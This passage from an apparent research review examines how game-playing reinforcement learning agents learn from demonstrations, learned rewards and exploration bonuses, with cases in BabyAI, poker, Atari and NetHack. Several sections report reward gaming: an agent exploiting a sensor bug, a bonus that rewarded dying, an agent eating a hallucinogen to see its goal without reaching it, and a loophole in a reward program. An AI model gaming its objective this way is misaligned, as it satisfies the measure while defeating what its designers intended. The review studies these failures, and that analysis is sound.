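| Open the door matching the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort objects by colour (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

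In two of these tasks, GRACE's reward worked much better than the game's own, probably because it also rewarded progress. One published program gives 100 when the target is directly in front of the agent and otherwise 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance in squares. An agent three squares away gets 0.25 per step. Staying beside the target for a whole 100-step game gives at most 50, so the agent still earns more reward by finishing the task. An earlier version gave the full 100 whenever the target was out of view, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. A person can spot such a loophole by reading the code, which is hardly possible with a neural network.

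The researchers wrote the last three tasks in the table themselves, so the language model couldn't have seen solutions to them in its training data. GRACE did no better than the game's reward on any of the three, and did much worse on the matching-door task. Yet its programs separated expert states from other states perfectly on every BabyAI task, including games held back from the search. As in the robot experiments by Tien and colleagues, accuracy on recordings didn't guarantee a reward that an agent could learn from.

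Sapora and colleagues describe errors caused by missing counterexamples. For the two-door task, the model often wrote a reward program that ignored the order of the doors. For the sorting task, the program sometimes ignored where the agent put the objects down. A single recording of the relevant mistake could correct such a program.

The difference between 8 and 2,000 games also overstates how much better GRACE learns from the same information. Its programs read a grid of codes for objects and colours, whereas GAIL's reward came from images. GRACE also drew on a language model's extensive prior knowledge of keys and doors. It did well on simulated robots and on clock tasks in a phone interface, but fell behind GAIL on Humanoid, where the state is a long list of numbers. Sapora and colleagues expect code to work poorly with raw pixels, so the method would be hard to apply to Atari screens.

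### Keeping the game's reward and replaying demonstrations

When a game rewards success, an agent can use demonstrations without learning a reward from them. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine et al., 2019) tests this with an agent called R2D3 on eight procedurally generated tasks in a 3D world. The agent sees only what is in front of it and has to reach a large apple, usually the only source of reward. In one task, it must find a bat, knock a ball off a stand, carry the ball to a sensor to open a door, and walk through. Colours and positions, and sometimes shapes, change from game to game, so copying a recorded sequence of moves doesn't work.

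Three people recorded 100 demonstrations per task. R2D3 stores these separately from its own play and learns from both, with the game's real rewards attached to each. For each of the 32 sequences in a training batch, it picks a demonstration with a fixed probability. The best probability was 1/256 on four of the six tasks that R2D3 learned, which means a demonstration appears about once in eight batches. Higher probabilities did worse overall, which Gulcehre and colleagues suggest may be due to overfitting to the demonstrations.

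R2D3 matched or beat the average human demonstrator on four of the eight tasks. The same agent without demonstrations never earned a positive reward on any task, and behavioural cloning didn't learn any of them either. The demonstrations seem to have helped by directing exploration. Long before it earned any reward in the bat-and-ball task, R2D3 was picking up and raising the bat, which agents without demonstrations rarely touched. R2D3 still learned slowly, training for at least ten billion steps on each task.

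This approach avoids the main problem of the learned rewards, because the apple is worth the same on every level, demonstrated or not. The demonstrations only have to get the agent to the apple often enough for it to learn from the real reward, but they still have to include successes. In one of the two tasks that R2D3 failed, throwing an object across a gap, only 54% of the demonstrations succeeded. After the team added 30 more demonstrations, every training run solved the task.

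The game's own reward can also have loopholes. One task required the agent to stack two blocks so that one kept pressing on a wall sensor, and all the demonstrators did this. R2D3 instead exploited a bug that kept the sensor active after the block had moved away. Its training gave it no reason to prefer the demonstrators' solution, since both led to the same reward, an apple. Once the researchers fixed the bug, the agent learned to stack the blocks.

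## Poker with a million recorded decisions and no folds

Most of the reward models so far learned from few demonstrations. Silue and colleagues had over a million recorded poker decisions, but no usable examples of folding. Their method, Hybrid-AIRL, adds direct imitation to adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). They first posted it in November 2025 and presented a shorter version at ESANN 2026, a conference on neural networks. An agent trained on the hybrid's reward beat one trained on the game's payoff. An agent trained on plain AIRL's reward lost almost as much as a player who folds every hand.

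### One payment per hand

Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. A player can fold (give up the hand and everything already bet), call (match the opponent's bet), raise, or, when facing no bet, check (pass without paying). The hand ends when someone folds or when both players show their cards after the last round. Each hand starts with two forced bets, a big blind and a small blind half its size, and the players swap blinds every hand.

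The payoff arrives only at the end and is a noisy measure of how well someone played, since a good call can lose when the opponent holds better cards. *RLCard* (Zha, Lai and colleagues, 2019), which presents a software toolkit for card games, estimates that a player can face about 10¹⁴ different situations. Even if no two of the million recorded decisions were alike, they would cover only one situation in 100 million, so a reward model has to generalise from similar recorded ones.

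By 2015, researchers had essentially solved this game without a learned reward. They used counterfactual regret minimisation, which repeatedly adjusts a strategy towards the actions that would have done better. Poker is still a useful test of whether a reward model can turn human play into frequent, informative rewards.

### Why the folds are missing

The recordings come from *Michael Maurer's IRC Poker Database* at the University of Alberta. From 1995 to 2001, a program logged more than 10 million hands from play-money games on a chat server. The regulars included a future world champion, and the higher tables admitted only players who had won consistently at lower ones.

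Nobody else sees the cards a player folds, so the log records the fold but not the cards. A reward model can't learn from this which hands to fold, so Silue and colleagues trained only on calls, raises and checks.

The data is probably missing more than folds. If a player calls twice and then folds, the cards they held when they called also stay hidden. A player who wins because the opponent folds usually doesn't show any cards either. The usable decisions would then come mostly from hands that both players thought worth playing to the end.

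Suppose an expert gets the same weak cards in the same situation 100 times, folds 90 times and calls 10 times. If all 10 calls lead to a showdown, the data contain 10 calls and no folds, and a behavioural clone learns to call every time. Ten times as much data would contain 100 calls and still no folds.

AIRL has the same problem. Fu and colleagues show that, after ideal training, AIRL's score for an action equals the logarithm of the expert's probability of choosing it. In this example, the correct scores are log 0.9, or about −0.11, for folding and log 0.1, or about −2.30, for calling. With the folds missing, calling scores log 1, or 0. If the agent can fold while the reward is being learned, the discriminator's only examples of folds come from the agent, so training pushes their score ever lower. If the agent can't fold, the network never trains on folds, and its score for them is arbitrary.

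A poker player who never folds can lose a lot of money. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, calculated how much some very simple strategies lose to the opponent best able to exploit them. Losses are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Strategy | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| Always fold | 750 |
| Always call | 1,163 |
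| Call or raise with equal probability | 2,407 |
| Always raise | 3,698 |

An agent that chose sensibly between calling and raising could do better than the last three, but a strong opponent would still profit from its weak hands.

### Imitation and noise in the adversarial loop

Hybrid-AIRL keeps AIRL's discriminator and adds a behavioural cloning term to the policy's loss, the quantity that training reduces:

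loss = (1 − α) × [−f(s,a) + log π(a|s)] + α × [−log π(a_E|s_E)]

The first bracket is AIRL's usual loss on the agent's own moves, where f is the learned reward. The second is an imitation loss on the recordings, where the expert took action a_E in state s_E. If the expert raised, the second bracket is 1.61 when the policy gives raising a probability of 20%, and 0.22 when it gives 80%. α sets the weight of the imitation loss, which guides the policy from the start, before the discriminator has learned anything useful.

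The second addition, which is optional, penalises the squared difference between f and the game's own reward on the expert's moves. Silue and colleagues switched it off for poker, so the learned reward there came from the players' choices and not from what they won.

The third addition is random noise, which Silue and colleagues add to the agent's actions before the discriminator evaluates them. This is meant to stop the discriminator from overfitting once the policy imitates the expert well. The noise is strong for the first examples in each batch and shrinks towards the last, so even late in training every batch contains both badly distorted and nearly clean actions.

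After this stage, a new agent trains on the learned reward alone. For poker, this agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate the return from each action. It trains against an opponent that plays at random.

### Losing almost as fast as a player who always folds

Silue and colleagues then ran a million simulated games, spread over 20 random seeds, against the toolkit's default DQN, which learns from the payoff alone. The agent with the hybrid's reward won 96 ± 14 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while the agent with plain AIRL's reward lost 693 ± 34 (± standard error).

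*DeepStack* (2017) explains that a player who always folds loses 1,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, for an average of 750. The AIRL agent did only 57 better, a difference of less than two standard errors, so its reward was nearly useless for beating this opponent.

One possible explanation is that the agent folded most of its hands. An ideally trained AIRL reward is the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, so an extra decision can't raise the total. Suppose four calls score −0.5 each, for a total of −2 before discounting, and the network happens to score a fold at −1. The agent then earns more by folding immediately, whatever its cards. But playing weak hands to the end could also lose a lot, and Silue and colleagues don't report how often either agent folded.

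The hybrid's margin looks large next to the minimum of 50 thousandths per hand that Johanson and colleagues say a strong professional should aim to win, but it came against the default DQN, which does not play at a professional level. Zha and colleagues trained such agents against random opponents and found that the agents played betting games very aggressively. In Leduc hold'em, a much smaller poker game, they raised or called at almost every decision. This works against a random player, who often folds good cards, but Zha and colleagues warn that a better opponent could easily exploit it.

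If the default agent also rarely folds in limit hold'em, another agent could beat it without ever folding. Two players who always play to the end and match each other's bets break even on average. If one of them bets an extra big blind in half the hands, choosing hands that win 60% of the time, that player gains 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) × 1,000 = 100 thousandths of a big blind per hand, about the same as the hybrid's margin. The hybrid's reward may therefore have captured which cards are worth betting on but not when to fold.

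Testing the hybrid agent against a stronger opponent wouldn't fully show how much the missing folds cost either. In the 2010 computer poker competition, the program PULPO lost only 9 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the top-ranked agent, yet Johanson and colleagues calculated that the best possible opponent could win 399 thousandths per hand from it. Applying the same calculation to the hybrid agent would measure the cost of the missing folds.

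### Separating the reward from the imitation

The tournament also compares agents that learned from different information. The default DQN used no human play, while the hybrid's reward came from a million human decisions. The hybrid agent in the tournament trained only on that reward, not on the decisions themselves. But a reward close to the logarithm of the expert's probabilities largely encodes what the expert would do, so training on it may amount to indirect imitation.

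Several additional agents could help to separate these effects:

| Agent to test | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| A behavioural clone of the recordings | Does learning a reward add anything to copying? |
| The same clone, trained further on the payoff | Is the game's own reward enough for an agent that starts from human play? |
| A new DQN rewarded with the log-probability that the clone gives each action | Does adversarial training produce a better reward than cloning does? |
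| The hybrid without its imitation term, and without its noise | Which addition made the difference in poker? |

The second of these agents could also learn to fold, since the payoff includes the loss from folding. Silue and colleagues report none of these tests for poker. They set out to compare the hybrid with plain AIRL and left comparisons with other recent methods to future work.

An earlier experiment suggests the first test matters. Jena, Liu and Sycara (2020), in *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning*, combined a cloning term with the adversarial method GAIL, using the same kind of weighted sum. In one experiment on simulated robots, they left the discriminator untrained, so its rewards carried no useful information. The agent still outperformed plain cloning and learned faster than GAIL. Such a hybrid can therefore provide some of its benefit without a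 meaningful learned reward.

How the methods are combined also matters. On a simulated hopping robot, an agent trained by cloning and then GAIL scored 14, compared with 3,036 for GAIL from scratch and 3,554 for the combination. Jena and colleagues tested only three random seeds, but the result suggests that cloning isn't always a good starting point for later training.

The closest evidence on cloning followed by training on payoff comes from language models playing Leduc hold'em. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate about 5,000 examples whose actions came from a poker solver. They then trained one version on the payoff through self-play and gave another a reward at every decision, based on how much better the solver rated the chosen action than the alternatives. The version rewarded at every decision did better,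 though it still lost an average of 9.8 chips per 100 games across eight opponents. The paper's table and text give different losses for the payoff version, 72.6 and 23.6, but both are larger than 9.8.

A hundred games per opponent is a small sample for poker. The solver's reward also covered every available action, including folding, so the result supports using frequent rewards when they are accurate. It doesn't show that a reward learned from incomplete human recordings would have the same advantage.

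### The best imitator may not yield the best reward

Silue and colleagues varied each addition separately, but on MountainCar instead of poker. MountainCar is a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. The state is two numbers, the car's position and speed, and the agent can push left, push right or do nothing.

An imitation weight of about 0.1 was enough for a large improvement over AIRL. With a weight of 1, the policy only imitated, no longer responded to the discriminator, and performed worse. The optional term that ties the learned reward to the game's reward helped at a weight of about 0.25 and hurt at a weight of 1. The noise worked best when it started high, and leaving a little at the end of each batch was often better than reducing it to zero.

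The imitation weight that produced the best policy did not necessarily produce the best reward for training a new agent. A likely reason is that a policy that quickly becomes good supplies few examples of bad play, as with McKinney and colleagues' simulated runner. The noise is meant to supply some of the missing bad actions, but it can't add folds to the expert's recorded decisions.

MountainCar also shows how a reward can undervalue an action. Plain AIRL's reward strongly favoured pushing right and never ranked doing nothing first, so the new agent didn't learn to rock the car. The hybrid's reward favoured each of the three actions in some situations. But the MountainCar expert could demonstrate all three, so this success doesn't show that the hybrid can handle an action missing from the data.

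### Recovering the folds

Poker's rules make some of the missing information recoverable. A seven and a two of different suits, a weak starting hand, make up 12 of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, so a player should receive them about 90 times in 10,000 hands. If they appear in the log only five times, the other 85 or so hands ended without the player showing them. Combined with the recorded number of folds, such counts could help estimate how often players fold each kind of starting hand. The estimate would be rough because winners hide cards too. Later betting rounds would be harder to reconstruct.

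Games between programs are another possible source. *A Dataset of Poker Hand Histories* (2025) contains about 278 million two-player limit hold'em hands from computer poker competitions, including duplicates. A competition server deals all the cards, so its logs could include folded cards. A reward learned from these games would reflect how programs play, and researchers would need to choose which programs count as experts.

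Adding the payoff to the learned reward would also give the agent evidence about folding without any demonstrations of it. A player who has put two big blinds into the pot and folds loses exactly two big blinds, whatever the hidden cards are. The two rewards would need comparable scales, however, because the learned reward's score for folding could otherwise outweigh the payoff.

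## Adding a learned bonus when the Atari score is available

In most of the experiments so far, the learned reward replaced the game's own. When a game already gives frequent rewards, an agent can train on both, but the benefit of adding a learned reward is less obvious. In the largest tests, two teams each added a learned exploration bonus to the score in about 60 Atari games. The standard bonus lowered scores in at least as many games as it raised them.

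These bonuses are learned from the agent's own play, not from demonstrations. The experiments therefore test the effect of adding a second dense reward to the Atari score, not how good the demonstrations have to be.

### A bonus for unfamiliar screens

The typical bonus is *random network distillation* (RND), which some of the researchers behind the curiosity-only Atari study introduced in 2018. It uses two neural networks that each turn a screen into a list of numbers. The target network has random weights that never change, so its output is arbitrary but always the same for a given screen. The predictor network learns to reproduce that output on the screens the agent visits. The bonus is the remaining error:

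bonus = ‖predictor(s) − target(s)‖²

Suppose the target outputs 0.2 and −0.5 for a new screen, and the predictor outputs 0.6 and −0.2. The bonus is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. After many visits to that screen, the predictor outputs 0.25 and −0.45, and the bonus drops to 0.005. The agent therefore earns a larger bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens.

The agent trains on the usual weighted sum, score + β × bonus. This bonus isn't potential-based, so it can conflict with the score. The conflict should fade as the bonus shrinks, but some games keep producing screens that look new, which can keep the bonus from shrinking.

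### Sixty games with a bonus tuned on one

Researchers usually tuned such bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent exploring at random almost never scores. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested whether the bonuses also work in other games. They added four bonuses, including RND, to Rainbow, a strong learning algorithm that stores past play and replays the most surprising steps more often. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, then trained agents on 60 games for 200 million frames each. The comparison agent had no bonus and explored only through occasional random moves.

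On Montezuma's Revenge, RND raised the average score from 780 to 5,199. Over all 60 games, it scored higher than the comparison agent in 25, lower in 34 and the same in one, but many of these differences were tiny. Excluding five games with negative scores, RND raised the score by more than 10% in six games and lowered it by more than 10% in 13. With RND, the score fell from 12,578 to 2,675 on Chopper Command and rose from 44,143 to 56,794 on Yars' Revenge.

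The bonus also mostly failed to help in hard games, where gains might have justified these losses. In six other games with sparse rewards, which researchers had classed as hard to explore, none of the bonuses clearly helped, and on Gravitar the comparison agent did much better than every agent with a bonus.

Tuning on a single unusual game doesn't explain the poor results either. Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and one other bonus on five easier games. They ended up with the same weight for RND as before, and neither bonus improved on easy games outside the five. They reached similar conclusions when they extended training to a billion frames on a smaller set of games.

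### Letting the score limit the bonus

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) uses a small navigation game to show how a bonus can distract an agent. A spot at the top of the map adds 1 to the score for every step the agent spends there. Dots appear at random places along a corridor at the bottom, so the corridor looks a little different in every game. The agent with RND did worse than one trained on the score alone, because collecting bonuses in the corridor was easier than finding the scoring spot.

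Their method, EIPO, trains one policy on the score alone and another on the score plus the bonus. The second policy should earn as much score as the best score-only policy could. Nobody knows that maximum, so EIPO compares the two policies as they train. The second policy's reward is

(1 + α) × score + bonus

and after each round of its training, α changes according to

new α = α − step size × (score of the bonus policy − score of the score-only policy)

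If the bonus policy scores lower than the other policy, the bracket is negative and α rises, which gives the score more weight relative to the bonus. If the bonus policy scores higher, α falls. The score has 1.5 times the weight of the bonus at the starting α of 0.5, and four times the weight when α is 3. In the navigation game, α fell while the agent was searching for the rewarded location and rose after the agent found it.

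The two policies learn from each other's games, which saves data but relies on them behaving similarly. Similarity alone didn't explain EIPO's results. Another method that kept the two policies close, but lacked EIPO's constraint on the score, did no better than RND with a rescaled score when each was compared with score-only training.

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games with PPO, another standard learning algorithm. Averaged over games, a run with RND had a 49% chance of beating a run trained on the score alone (confidence interval 46% to 52%), while a run with EIPO had a 65% chance (62% to 67%).

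The next table shows how many games each method scored higher or lower in, on average, than the same algorithm without a bonus. Both teams list scores for 60 games, and the table includes every difference, however small.

| Training reward | Algorithm | Higher | Lower | Same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score + RND | Rainbow | 25 (42%) | 34 (57%) | 1 |
| Score + RND | PPO | 29 (48%) | 29 (48%) | 2 |
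| Rescaled score + RND | PPO | 37 (62%) | 21 (35%) | 2 |
| Rescaled score + RND that fades out | PPO | 35 (58%) | 22 (37%) | 3 |
| EIPO | PPO | 44 (73%) | 12 (20%) | 4 |

EIPO lowered scores in far fewer games than plain RND did. On James Bond, RND cut the score from 13,416 to 3,972, while EIPO reached 15,352. On Montezuma's Revenge, where the score-only agent earned almost nothing, EIPO kept RND's gain. But it sometimes lost such gains, as on Gopher, where RND raised the score from 5,544 to 13,036 and EIPO scored 4,929. EIPO also uses the rescaled score, and Chen and colleagues list no score-only agent with that rescaling, so the bonus may not account for all of the improvement.

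The two studies also differ on which games RND helps. Both found some difference in 56 of the games they share, but the direction matched in only 24, which is no better than chance. Some of these differences are probably noise. Others may depend on the learning algorithm, so a result from one agent is a poor guide to whether a bonus will help another agent in the same game.

### Demonstrations and the score without a reward model

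A bonus learned from demonstrations would have to beat a stronger baseline than these agents did, because the same demonstrations can help an agent without a reward model, as they did with R2D3. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) introduced DQfD, the algorithm that Ibarz and colleagues later used with their learned reward.

During its first 750,000 updates, on the recordings alone, DQfD learns Q-values from the recorded scores. The extra loss that favours the human's action is

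loss = max over a of [Q(s,a) + margin] − Q(s, human's action)

The margin is 0.8 for every action except the human's, where it is zero. If the human's action has a value of 2.0 and the best alternative has a value of 1.5, the loss is (1.5 + 0.8) − 2.0 = 0.3. If the best alternative has a value of 1.0, the loss is zero, because 1.0 + 0.8 is less than 2.0.

Most actions in most states never appear in the recordings, so their Q-values start out arbitrary. Ordinary Q-learning copies the highest value in the next state back to the current one, which would spread any arbitrary high values through the network, so the margin term holds those values down. Once the agent starts playing, it learns from the real score in both its own games and the recordings.

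A person recorded between three and twelve games on each of 42 Atari titles. The recordings ranged from 5,574 steps for Road Runner to 75,472 for Q\*bert. In the first million steps of play, DQfD did better than the same kind of agent without demonstrations on 41 of the 42 titles. The other agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the best recorded game on 14 titles, while pure imitation fell short of the human on every title.

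The advantage in final scores was much less consistent. Over each agent's best stretch of three million steps, DQfD scored higher on 20 games and lower on 22.

| Game | Recorded steps | Best recorded game | DQfD | No demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 32,907 | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 17,949 | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 |
| Private Eye | 10,899 | 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 |
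| Road Runner | 5,574 | 20,200 | 50,200 | 51,688 |
| Enduro | 42,058 | 803 | 1,930 | 2,199 |
| Video Pinball | 10,051 | 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 |

Demonstrations helped most in games where the agent would otherwise rarely have scored. On Enduro and Video Pinball, the agent without demonstrations far outplayed the human, and training DQfD to keep imitating the human may have held it back, as Ibarz and colleagues later found on Enduro. A weak demonstrator doesn't always hold DQfD back. On Breakout, DQfD outscored the agent without demonstrations, 308 to 275, even though the best demonstration scored only 79.

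To show that a reward model adds something, researchers would need to give it the same demonstrations as DQfD, add its reward to the same score, and outperform DQfD. None of these studies tested this, because neither of the large bonus studies used demonstrations, and Ibarz and colleagues replaced the score instead of adding to it.

### Dilution in two recent studies

With a second reward, either reward can make the other count for less. Researchers sometimes call this problem *dilution*.

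Tan, Yan and Yang (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model read a partly trained agent's recorded play, pick out critical moments, and score the agent's actions there. They added these scores to the environment reward. In Pong, which they set up with a sparse reward, the average return rose from 0.3 to 0.5. If every episode ends in +1 or −1, the win rate rose from 65% to 75%. They also tested three simulated robots, which they call games although the task is just to move forward without falling. The robots already received dense rewards, and adding the language model's scores improved their returns by 4% to 9%.

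Tan and colleagues suggest that a dense environment reward may dilute the language model's reward, but their experiments don't isolate this effect. They weighted the language model's reward at 0.5 in Pong and 0.1 for the robots, after finding that these values worked best, so it already had less influence on the robots. Percentages also exaggerate the contrast between Pong and the robots, because Pong's return started close to zero. A cleaner test would compare versions of the same game with sparse and dense rewards.

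An auxiliary reward can also dilute the success signal. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AtomicRL* with robot arms rather than games, on ten long manipulation tasks that reward only final success. They trained a model on demonstrations to estimate the robot's progress and used its estimates as a dense auxiliary reward. The table shows success rates with their own learning method.

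| Auxiliary reward | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 87.8% |
| Constant progress reward | 89.0% |
| Reward for each completed subtask | 89.4% |
| Progress reward that fades out | 89.6% |

Fading worked best, which fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that dense rewards guide a weak policy well but later draw it towards local gains. However, the evidence is thin. Their main tests used 50 trials per task, or 500 in all. If this comparison did too, fading beat the constant reward by three trials and the subtask reward by one. With ordinary PPO, adding the constant progress reward raised success from 78.2% to 81.8%, so even an auxiliary reward that did not fade was better than none.

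### Why a second reward may not help, and what to do about it

One reason a bonus may not help is that the agent would have learned the same thing without it. On Venture, RND raised the PPO agent's score from 102 to 1,150, while Rainbow reached 1,592 with no bonus and 1,555 with one. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow already gets some of the benefit of a bonus by replaying surprising steps, since an agent can learn from a rare event by replaying it often instead of seeking it out again.

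In some tasks, a bonus is provably redundant. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) analyses a memory task in which the agent must reproduce a dictated sequence and the episode ends at the first mistake. The agent can see more only by giving more correct answers, so any non-negative bonus for what it sees favours the same behaviour as the task reward. When each correct answer earns a reward, adding the bonus does not change which policies are best.

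The way to deal with a redundant bonus is to try a stronger learner without it, and to leave the bonus out if it adds nothing. But a learned reward can still help when the score is frequent, as one did in NetHack.

Competition between objectives is a different problem because the bonus changes the agent's behaviour for the worse. In Kaboom, the screen flashes bright colours when the player dies. Chen and colleagues found that these flashes earned a high reward from ICM, a curiosity bonus that rewards badly predicted events, so the agent was rewarded for dying. Even an agent that maximises its bonus perfectly may not explore well. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) constructed a simple environment in which maximising several common bonuses, including prediction error, fails to produce the most informative experience.

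A potential-based reward doesn't compete with the game score, and the same is true of hand-written potential-based rewards in strategy games. For other bonuses, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests reducing the weight over time so that a persistent bonus doesn't bias the final policy. A fixed schedule may fade the bonus at the wrong time. In most Atari games, EIPO relied less on the bonus as training went on, but in Carnival it used the bonus more near the end, just as the score jumped. An EIPO run had a 59% chance of beating a run with a fixed fading schedule.

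These remedies gave different results on Elevator Action. The score-only agent earned 45,704, and adding RND cut this to 9,778. Rescaling the score raised the result only to 12,121, and fading the bonus as well raised it to 19,251. EIPO, which responds directly to lost score, reached 48,303. EIPO can't always prevent the damage, because the bonus never disappears completely from its formula. It still performed poorly with ICM on Enduro, where the bonus and the score conflict sharply.

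Sometimes the bonus and the score reward have mismatched scales. Chen and colleagues calculated the weight that would make the bonus about as large as the score reward in six games. It was 5 in Venture, 23 in James Bond and 388 in Enduro, so a single weight for all games makes the bonus dominant in some and negligible in others. Rescaling the score reward by a running measure of its spread helps. In James Bond, this alone brought the score of the agent with RND from 3,972 back up to 13,474, level with the score-only agent.

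Hester and colleagues handled large differences in reward size within a single game by training on the logarithm of one plus the size of each reward, keeping its sign. A reward of 10 becomes 2.4 and one of 25,000 becomes 10.1. Capping every reward at 1, the usual practice, would make the two equal.

However, making the bonus about as large as the reward from the score doesn't always help. It improved RND's results on James Bond but worsened them on Yars' Revenge. The right weight may also differ between parts of a game, so *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts it for each state.

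The last problem is that a learned bonus keeps changing the target for the value estimate. Suppose a new room gives a bonus of 1 on early visits and 0.1 later. The agent has learned that the corridor leading there is valuable, so it keeps going back until its estimate falls to match the smaller bonus. By then, the bonuses elsewhere have changed too. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that tracking a changing bonus makes exploration inherently inefficient, and proposes exploring with a tree search instead of training a policy to maximize the bonus.

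Adjusting the weight α during training can make this problem worse, because the total reward then changes even where the bonus doesn't. Chen and colleagues found that their value network had trouble learning while α kept changing, so they trained it on the unweighted sum of the score and the bonus and used α only when updating the policies.

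## Rewards from broad data in NetHack and Minecraft

The exploration bonuses in the Atari studies rewarded whatever the agent had seldom seen, useful or not. A person new to a dungeon game can do better because they already know that doors lead to other rooms and that starving is bad. Text and video on the internet contain a lot of this knowledge. Researchers have used it to build rewards for NetHack and Minecraft, two games so varied that a few recordings cover very little of them.

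In NetHack, an agent trained only on such a reward scored higher than one trained on the game score, and an agent trained on both did best. But on another NetHack task, a similar combination of rewards produced an agent that ate a hallucinogen, which made it see its goal without reaching it.

### Comparing messages

In NetHack, a game from 1987, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon with more than 50 levels and carry it back to the surface. The levels change from game to game, death is permanent, and a winning game usually lasts tens of thousands of turns. The score rises when the player kills a monster, picks up gold or reaches a deeper level, so it is a fairly dense reward, but learning from it is still hard. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports that in a 2021 contest, hand-programmed agents had more than four times the median score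 of agents based on neural networks.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, took advantage of the short messages that NetHack prints on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." Their method has five steps:

1. An ordinary agent trains on the score for a billion steps. The team records 100 of its games after every 100 million steps and does the same for ten separately trained agents, which makes about 10,000 games.
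2. From these games, the team draws 500,000 pairs of screens.
3. Llama 2 70B, a language model, reads the two messages in each pair and picks the better one or neither. The prompt first asks it what it knows about NetHack. It also gives a one-sentence hint that killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs are good.
4. A small network learns to score single messages from these choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula. When Llama picked neither, training pushes the two messages towards equal scores.
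5. A new agent trains on the network's reward, either alone or added to the score. The network itself no longer changes.

The language model only has to compare events, such as finding a hidden door and bumping into solid rock, and pick the better one. It never receives the map or chooses a move.

Before the agent receives the reward, the method adjusts it:

reward = r(message) / N³ if r(message) is at least the median, and 0 otherwise

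Here r is the network's score and N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. A message worth 1 the first time is worth 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third. Even if the agent could trigger it forever, the rewards would total only about 1.2, so the agent gains little by going in circles, unlike in the maze. When Klissarov and colleagues removed this division, the method failed. The reward encouraged the agent to pick up armour and weapons, but its set of actions didn't let it use them, and it got stuck in endless attempts.

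The cut-off at the median reduces noise from Llama's mistakes, but it also discards information. The network gave some of its lowest scores to messages about kicking the player's pet kitten. After the cut-off, such a message gets zero reward, the same as a dull message.

### Why a frequent score left room for improvement

Agents trained on the score learned to hurry downstairs, since each new level brings points and often gold. Deeper levels also have stronger monsters, which these agents were not yet strong enough to fight. Agents trained only on the learned reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer, which also earned them more points. Agents trained on both rewards died sooner than those trained on the learned reward alone, but they used their better fighting skills to go deeper, collect more gold and score higher.

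The score changes often, but it gives little credit to actions whose benefits come much later. If opening a door leads to 50 points 500 moves later, then with γ = 0.99 those points are worth 50 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.33, when the agent opens the door. The agent also has to work out which of the 500 moves mattered. The learned reward gives it credit as soon as it opens the door. Klissarov and colleagues compare this reward to a value function because it reflects what an event is likely to lead to. However, Motif adds it as an ordinary reward rather than as a change in potential, so the best policy isn't guaranteed to stay the same.

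The longer lives may have a simpler explanation, the survival bias that affected some of the Atari agents. Because of the cut-off, the learned reward is rarely if ever negative, and an agent that survives sees more messages. To check what the language model contributed, the team trained agents with a reward of 1 for every message, whatever its content. These agents did not come close to Motif, so Llama's choices evidently mattered. The standard exploration bonuses, including random network distillation, didn't significantly improve on the score-only agent either.

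The score also rewards some things that few players would do. Every NetHack character starts with a pet, and killing it earns points and leaves more monsters for the agent to kill. The agent trained only on the score killed its pet in 99.4% of games. The agent trained only on the learned reward did so in 33.4% of games, with a spread of about 25 percentage points, even though nobody had told it to spare the pet.

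With the weight of the learned reward fixed at 0.1, the agent scored highest when the game's score also had a weight of around 0.1. Larger weights on the score tended to lower the result, until the agent did no better than one trained on the score alone. The game's own reward seems to have outweighed the learned one.

### How little the source games had to show

Agents of modest skill played the games in Motif's dataset, and the trained agents sometimes doubled those agents' scores. Klissarov and colleagues tested how far they could reduce the quality and variety of the data. In both cases, they trained the final agent on the learned reward and the score together.

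To reduce the data's quality, they discarded every pair that included a screen from a game scoring above a limit of 1,300, 1,000, 700 or 400 points. Performance dropped only slightly at limits down to 700 but collapsed at 400. To reduce the data's variety, they removed 5%, 15%, 25% or 35% of games from each end of the score range. Performance again held up well until the 35% cut.

Each cut also made the dataset smaller. Removing 25% from each end leaves half of the screens, but a pair is kept only if both of its screens are, so about a quarter of the pairs remain, or 125,000. Removing 35% from each end leaves 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, or 45,000. This roughly matches the paper's figures of about 100,000 pairs where the method still worked and a few tens of thousands where it failed. The method may therefore have failed because the data lacked variety or because there were too few pairs. Training on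 45,000 random pairs from the full range of games would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

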